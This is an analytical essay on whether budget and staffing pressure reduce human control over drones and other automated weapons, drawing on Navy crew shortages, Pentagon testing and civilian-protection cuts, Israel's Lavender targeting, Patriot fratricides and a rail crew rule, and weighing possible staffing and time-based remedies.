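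Crew shortages probably made sailors more tired, and tired sailors make more mistakes. But optimal manning had ended five years before the collisions, and a full crew with the same gaps in training might still have hit another ship. The cuts of the 2000s therefore explain the deaths less well than the Navy's continuing practice of sending ships to sea without enough sailors.

That practice continued after the accidents. Navy Times (2021) reported that the shortfall in crews grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020. A Navy spokeswoman pointed to growth in the number of posts, which can widen the shortfall even if no sailors leave. The Navy had also been comparing its crews with the number of posts it could afford to fund, not the number its workload studies said it needed, so a ship could count as fully crewed with fewer sailors than it required. It has since changed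 its guidance to use the required number, according to GAO, but many ships remained understaffed. Military Times (2023) reported that officials were still developing a 15-year plan to crew the fleet fully in 2023.

### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee, independently of the military services, tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Such tests could show, for example, whether one operator can manage several armed aircraft.

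On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), left the office's legal duties in place and required it to drop "non-statutory or redundant functions". Hegseth said this would save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, had helped trigger the order.

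Sources differ on the size of the original staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The posts listed in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89, and Military Times (2025) reported 82 civilians. The cut to 30 was therefore between 63 and 76 percent. Even on the largest count, the cut removed only 96 posts, far too few to save $300 million in salaries, so most of the promised saving must have come from elsewhere. The order also ended the office's contractor support.

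The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times (2026) reported that some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. Based on the figure of 126 posts, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

Staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. A halt to one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. This is good evidence that oversight weakened, but it comes largely from the people whose office Hegseth had cut, and GAO's findings do not identify a weapon that failed as a result. In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials told Air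 & Space Forces Magazine that weapons might arrive sooner, but at the risk of losing independent scrutiny.

Congress pushed back with a new law that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). "Enough" is open to argument, as is "appropriate" human judgment. Another, firmer provision bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational testing, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

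By January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts. Its cyber program was back to nine of its original ten posts, while the land warfare group had five of 19. The legal protection may have helped the cyber program, but the group for space and strategic weapons also recovered, to nine of 14. In June the office was still analyzing how many people it needed. By the end of July it had removed its public annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the effects of the cuts. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon maintains the cuts save money.

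### The staff who work to prevent civilian deaths

Federal law also requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, to follow it, and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. None of these duties changed in 2025. About 200 people had worked on reducing civilian harm across the military, according to ProPublica. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported that the center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that the team at Central Command fell from ten people to one.

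Stars and Stripes (2025) linked the cuts in the civilian-protection program to a wish to let commanders focus on "lethality"; cost was not the main reason. An Army official quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) described the change as streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining". Joseph Votel, a retired general and former head of Central Command, told NPR (2025) that heavy civilian casualties can undermine a mission. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the program, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

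In February 2025 two senior officials proposed eliminating or shrinking the center. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but many of the staff had left or moved to other jobs, the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and the program's steering committee had stopped meeting. One regional or functional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change.

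The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its own policy, and asked for a plan to meet the law. The Under Secretary for Policy saw no need for a plan and replied that the center complied because it still had full-time staff. The law requires a center and lists its tasks, but officials can evidently still argue that nine people are enough.

The Pentagon has been developing software to do some of the work. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilians in an area by 97 percent, according to The Intercept. At that rate, one person could produce as many assessments as 33 did before. If the assessments are as good, that would more than make up for the lost staff on this one task, but the software does not inspect bombed sites or interview witnesses.

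The cuts most clearly reduced the military's ability to learn about its mistakes. In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. Airwars, a British monitoring group, has recorded hundreds of incidents there, which a one-person team could hardly have examined in full.

It is harder to say that the cuts caused civilian deaths. Before Minab, commanders bypassed warnings they already had. Slow hiring and poor guidance from the steering committee had also put the program in trouble before 2025. One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. A review of the policy is due by the end of 2026, and Defense One reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

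### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In Gaza the pressure came from a demand for targets, not a shortage of money. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people it suspected of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

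A human still had to approve each target. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each, mostly checking that the person was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind Lavender's choice. The army had also widened the range of people it would target this way. Fortune (2024) reported that it had earlier reserved assassination for senior Hamas operatives whom it had assessed thoroughly.

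The army disputes this account, saying that the system's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before each strike, according to Sumability's summary of CNN's reporting, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. Both sides agree that people approved the strikes but disagree about how carefully they reviewed the targets. The officers are unnamed and were describing the early part of the war, so 20 seconds is not an average for the whole campaign.

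If the figures are right, a lack of staff does not explain the haste. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Thirty-one people could have spent ten minutes on each name in that time. The sources also told +972 that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000. Checking that the target was male would have caught only the women among those errors. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a later +972 Magazine article, notes that software that generates targets rapidly creates a need to authorize them rapidly.

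### A minimum crew for trains

American freight railroads have the same reason as the Pentagon to replace people with machines, but they are subject to an outside regulator. Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railroads then moved to one. In 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew size in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying its accident data did not show one-person trains to be less safe. After a court overturned the withdrawal, the agency issued a rule in 2024 that generally requires two people on board.

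The railroads sued, arguing among other things that the regulator had ignored substantial labor costs. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all their arguments by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. According to BLET, the train drivers' union, the Trump administration had defended the rule, which it inherited from President Biden.

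The rule has exceptions. Smaller railroads can keep long-standing one-person operations, or start new ones that don't carry hazardous cargo, if they notify the regulator and adopt certain safety measures. A large railroad has to show that one person would be as safe as two, wait for public comment and, if approved, report its safety data every year. The public can therefore see which railroads want smaller crews. In April 2026 the regulator asked for comments on First Coast Railroad's request to run trains with one person, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

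The rule has mostly preserved staffing rather than raised it, since most trains already had two people when it took effect. It is less certain that the second person prevents accidents. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that no substantial data support the requirement. The regulator replied that a second person can apply hand brakes and catch a tired colleague's mistakes, and the court held that the regulator did not need perfect statistics before acting.

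### How far the cases carry over to drones

The organizations that cut or stretched their staff also judged whether the remaining people were enough. A numerical standard did not prevent this in the Navy, which rewrote its staffing formula and also sent ships out with fewer people than the formula required. A large railroad, by contrast, cannot approve its own one-person crews. The Air Force's minimum of ten crews per patrol is closer to the Navy's standard than to the railroad rule.

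The cases are better evidence that staffing can shrink under a fixed rule than that cost causes the cuts. Saving money was the main aim only in the Navy, and one of several aims in the testing office. Organizations can also respond to a shortage by doing less, as the Air Force did when it cut its patrols. Auditors and reporters look at staff cuts mainly when something goes wrong, so a handful of bad cases cannot show how often such cuts do harm.

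Lavender is the closest parallel to officers approving targets from the Maven Smart System, but it is less comparable to a Reaper crew that has watched one house for hours. The Navy's tired sailors resemble drone crews working at a low crew ratio, but a collision at sea is obvious, while a mistaken drone strike can go unrecorded unless somebody investigates. The Pentagon has cut the staff who would help investigate such strikes.

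The railroad rule exempts trains run by remote control, so regulators have not applied its crew minimum to the operation most like a drone's. Its test for exceptions would be easier to apply to drones. A similar test could require the Air Force to show somebody outside the service, before changing the ratio, that one crew with three armed aircraft is as safe as three crews with one each. The Pentagon's testing office would be an obvious candidate to review the evidence, if it had the staff.

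## The argument that budget pressure will make human control a formality

Some writers on military robots expect human control to shrink to a signature on decisions that software has already made, and they count cost among the reasons. Nobody sets out the whole case in one place. Put together from its parts, it has five premises:

1. People are the costly or scarce part of keeping an armed drone on patrol.
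2. Planners who are short of money or people cut the staff who watch and decide, and not something else.
3. Beyond some number of aircraft or targets per person, each strike gets less attention than real judgment needs.
4. Rules on human control set no minimum staff, so a military can comply with an overstretched crew.
5. Nothing else restores the staff, whether commanders, courts, accidents or public anger.

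If all five are true, a person will go on approving every strike, but the approval will be worth very little.

### Who argues what

Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, comes closest to making the full argument. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), he wrote that remotely operated robots need many support staff, and that US planners wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large robot attack. Since one soldier cannot steer several robots alone, software would have to make more of the decisions. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011), he had predicted that a person would stay in the process but that their role would become "vanishingly small".

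Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who worked on the Pentagon's early policies for autonomous weapons, accepts the premise about people and wants the military to act on it. In AFCEA's *Robotic Swarms Possess Paradigm-Shifting Potential*, he says that if one person directed many vehicles, the number of vehicles in a fight would no longer depend on the number of troops. But he rejects the conclusion that human control will become a formality, and in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) predicted that combat would always require human judgment.

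The argument's premise about attention comes from Cummings, the former Navy fighter pilot who co-wrote the study of operators with four simulated drones. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she wrote that operators who face life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with too much information, are "very far from meaningful human control". She also thought meaningful human control might be a red herring, and wanted militaries to prove instead that their weapons work.

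The most fatalistic version of this argument is in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" want AI to replace human operators because it is faster and potentially cheaper.

### How control eroded in air defense

The best evidence that human control can shrink while the rule stays the same comes from systems that shoot down aircraft and missiles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cataloged 28 of them and looked closely at four that had brought down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that software upgrades had taken over the operators' work gradually, without any single decision to hand control to a machine. Operators who had once chosen targets ended up monitoring the software's choices. The upgrades also made the systems more complex, so operators had to understand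 more even though they had less to do.

The American Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how the Army's use of these modes changed. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. After the war, the Army was confident in the system and reduced its crews' experience and training.

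In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These were two of only 11 engagements. According to Bode and Watts, the officer who made the decision on the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

A law in force since 1987 allows such systems to fire only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody had defined an affirmative human decision. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement for human control met even if there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

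The Patriot's history is strong evidence that a military can satisfy a vague rule with very little human control, but it shows little about the role of cost. Bode and Watts trace the automation mainly to the need to track more targets than people can, and to track them faster. Hawley blames complacency for the cuts in training, although shorter training also saves money.

Their study has limits too. Bode and Watts examined systems that had failed, so they cannot say how often operators prevent a mistake. One of their four cases also involved less automation than the others. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating its Tor-M1 missile system manually. The crew had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach its commanders.

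### Are people the costly part?

Pilots are only about 6 percent of the people needed for a patrol, so giving each of them more aircraft cannot save much. Scharre himself estimated that using uncrewed aircraft in contested areas could save $53 billion in procurement and $2 billion in operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Future of Autonomy Isn’t Autonomous*. If he is right, nearly all of the saving would come from cheaper hardware.

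The premise is much stronger if it covers everyone on the patrol. At the Congressional Budget Office's median rates, the 170 people cost about $19 million a year, or $190 million over ten years. The four Reapers they support cost about $120 million, and four of the planned replacements would cost about $40 million without sensors or weapons. Over ten years, the people already cost more than the aircraft, and the gap will widen as aircraft get cheaper.

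Most of those people are maintainers and analysts. A planner would save more by cutting their posts than by sharing pilots between aircraft. Those cuts could weaken supervision, because the analysts do much of it.

### Do planners cut the people who watch?

The Air Force often responded to strain without giving each operator more aircraft. It cut its patrols from 65 to 60, paid bonuses and trained hundreds of new pilots, until it had more pilots than authorized posts. The Army has responded similarly to strain on its Patriot units, and plans to enlarge the force by a quarter, according to TWZ, a defense news site. General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, called the units its "most stressed force element" and said one battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days.

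Military habits also slow automation. Scharre wrote in 2015 that one person could already fly several aircraft, and that the main obstacle was the cultural assumption that a pilot commands only one. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) lists eight bottlenecks, including cultural inertia, testing requirements and political obstacles.

But each aircraft can get less supervision even if nobody cuts any posts. CNAS's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) presents control of several vehicles as a way to get more combat power from the same number of people. Suppose the Air Force buys 500 of the new drones and flies 125 patrols with them, but keeps only the 560 pilots that 56 patrols need today. The number of pilots per patrol would fall from ten to about 4.5.

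A more accurate premise is therefore that planners add aircraft faster than they add people. They did so when the number of patrols was growing fastest and the crew ratio fell as low as 6:1. Bureaucratic delay helps only if the services use the time to train more people.

### How little attention is too little

Writers who have tried to define real judgment describe conditions for it but give no number of minutes or aircraft. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five kinds of control:

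1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects one target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey accepts the first kind, and the second if the person has enough time to deliberate. He rejects having a person approve a single target proposed by the computer, because people tend to trust a computer's suggestion. In an experiment by Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles, operators working this way were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

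Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around the target, and be able to question the software's output. An operator with too many aircraft would first lose track of what is happening around each target, since nobody can follow events in several places at once.

One objection is that a pilot could oversee several aircraft in transit and hand over all but one before a strike. This would work well as a rule, but a squadron short of pilots may have nobody free to take the other aircraft.

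A different objection concerns swarms. In Roght's interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (2017), Scharre says that a person can direct fewer than ten separate vehicles but could give one order to a swarm of 1,000. He is probably right about telling a swarm where to go. But if the swarm then finds 40 trucks that might be military, somebody has to judge each one or approve the attack without looking at them.

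Cummings raises a more serious challenge by suggesting that the operator may be the wrong person to worry about. For a fixed target such as a bridge, a team plans the attack over days or weeks, and a senior official approves it with legal advice. The pilot only has to deliver the weapon, and a missile can do that more accurately. She therefore thinks the most meaningful control is the decision about which targets to attack and under what conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise proposes replacing the concept of human control with that of human command.

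This is a good reason not to judge every weapon by the number of people watching it fly. Staff are still needed, though, because somebody has to check the target before the official approves it. One of Cummings's own examples is the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The planners had used faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the error. Information also goes out of date. Human Rights Watch (2025) told governments in the Geneva talks that the effectiveness of limits set before an attack depends on their quality and on how far ahead they are set.

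### Would a minimum number of people help?

The published American and British rules set no minimum, so that part of the argument is correct. It is harder to say whether a minimum would improve decisions. At Uruzgan, US forces attacked a civilian convoy even though seven screeners and a Predator crew were watching.

Cummings describes a similar failure over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know. One government investigation found 130 human errors. An additional controller might not have prevented the shootdown, because that person could have been misinformed too.

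A minimum could also be as easy to satisfy as the 1987 law. If one untrained operator has no real control, a rule requiring two would only add a second person without it. Hawley goes further, saying that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

These cases show that having enough people is not sufficient, but it can still be necessary. The screeners at Uruzgan reported children, and the crew dismissed the warning. If nobody had been free to watch the video, there would have been no warning at all. A useful staffing minimum would have to cover training as well as numbers, and give the people watching a direct way to reach the commander.

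### What could bring the staff back

Accidents sometimes lead a military to restore human control. After Patriot crews shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before firing. The F-18 was still shot down, because an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system was in automatic mode and fired. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from shooting without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also added checks and taught crews to question the system's output, but it did not make the training substantially longer.

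The Army found it easier to add approvals than expertise, perhaps because taking authority away from a crew requires only an order, while longer training requires instructors and time. The restriction was also easy to tolerate because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. The dead were British and American aircrew, whose own services had strong reasons to investigate, but civilians killed by a drone may get no such inquiry.

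Public anger may not protect human control, because inadequate supervision is hard to see. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, distinguishes AI that offers a person options from AI that acts without authorization. Its hypothesis was that people would be least willing to support fully autonomous lethal force. But an exhausted officer who approves every suggestion is still using AI that offers options, so people who strongly oppose killer robots might not notice that human control has become a formality.

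Defense spending has grown since 2021, when CSIS described a Pentagon with a flat five-year budget that was looking for efficiency savings. The extra money could pay for more people to supervise aircraft. But if it buys only more aircraft, each person will have more of them to supervise.

The pace of war may matter more than money. In Iran, commanders in a hurry bypassed warnings about old intelligence, though heeding them would have taken time but little money. The haste that Israeli officers described in approving Lavender's targets did not come from a shortage of funds either. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), people become unable to scrutinize a decision when they have to move too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over checking. Any of these can happen in a well-funded military.

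### Do rules make any difference?

A strong version of the argument is that human control will become a formality whatever the rules say. The Patriot is a counterexample. The Air Force's new rule took away the crews' power to fire on their own authority, and it was still in effect 14 years later. The crew minimum for American freight trains has also survived pressure from railroads that wanted to save on labor. Bode and Watts, who have the most detailed evidence of erosion of human control, explicitly deny that further automation of weapons is inevitable.

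The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that rules without numbers tend to erode. The 1987 law never changed, yet the human decision it required came to mean less over time. But a number is not enough on its own. The Navy had precise crew requirements and lowered them by changing its assumptions about the workweek. The Army's original guidance against using the Patriot's automatic mode was also clear, but the Army dropped it when it wanted to shoot down ballistic missiles. A rule is more likely to last if it contains something an auditor can measure and if the organization under pressure cannot rewrite it alone.

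### Four possible remedies

**A limit that varies by task** would let one pilot oversee several aircraft in transit but only one during a strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) support the general approach. They reject a single standard for all autonomous weapons because some defensive systems may need less human control than a weapon searching for targets in a town. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* also recommends tailoring command of drone wingmen to the type of mission.

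Such a limit would preserve most of the saving in pilots if few aircraft needed their own pilot at any one time. Deciding when a strike begins would be difficult. A squadron short of pilots would be tempted to classify a flight as surveillance for as long as possible, so the limit should start at an event recorded in the logs, such as the pilot's first report of a target to the ground force. The limit would not have helped at Uruzgan, where the Predator already had its own crew.

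A minimum time per decision would do more for people approving targets from a list. Human Rights Watch pointed out that emergency stop controls are useful only if the operator has time to use them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of automated decisions to match what people can supervise. A ten-minute minimum would have ruled out the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described. It would also make defense against incoming missiles impossible, so missile defense systems would need an exemption.

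The minimum would be easy to evade, because an officer could open a file and wait until the required time had passed. The software would need to record which images and reports the officer had opened, and auditors would have to compare some of those records with the decisions. Negotiators in Geneva could add a minimum time for each engagement, if the countries that oppose binding rules let them. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), paragraph 36 of the draft text that governments discussed in September includes restrictions on time and on the number of engagements.

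Publishing staffing figures would expose any erosion of human control, though it wouldn't forbid it. Bode and Watts want states to allow scrutiny of how they use existing weapons. For an air campaign, a government could publish the number of targets, the number of people who checked them and the hours they spent. With those figures, outsiders could have calculated the average checking time in Iran instead of guessing the size of the staff. An enemy might learn something from current figures, but much less from totals released a year later. Congress would have to require publication, since the Pentagon has already taken its testing office's public reports off the internet.

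The most useful change would be to close the staffing gap in the current directive by making staffing part of a weapon's review. The Pentagon would approve a drone with a stated crew, amount of training and maximum number of aircraft per operator, and a service would need a new review to change any of these.

The tests would have to use the same number of operators as the service planned to use in war. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that operators supervise less well when each monitors several vehicles under time pressure, an effect testers can measure. The tests would also have to include surprises. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

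A review of this kind could also justify a smaller crew. Cummings argues that if autonomous weapons ever prove better than people at identifying targets, militaries will be obliged to use them. If tests run by somebody outside the service showed that one operator with four drones caught as many planted mistakes as four full crews, there would be little reason to insist on the extra people.
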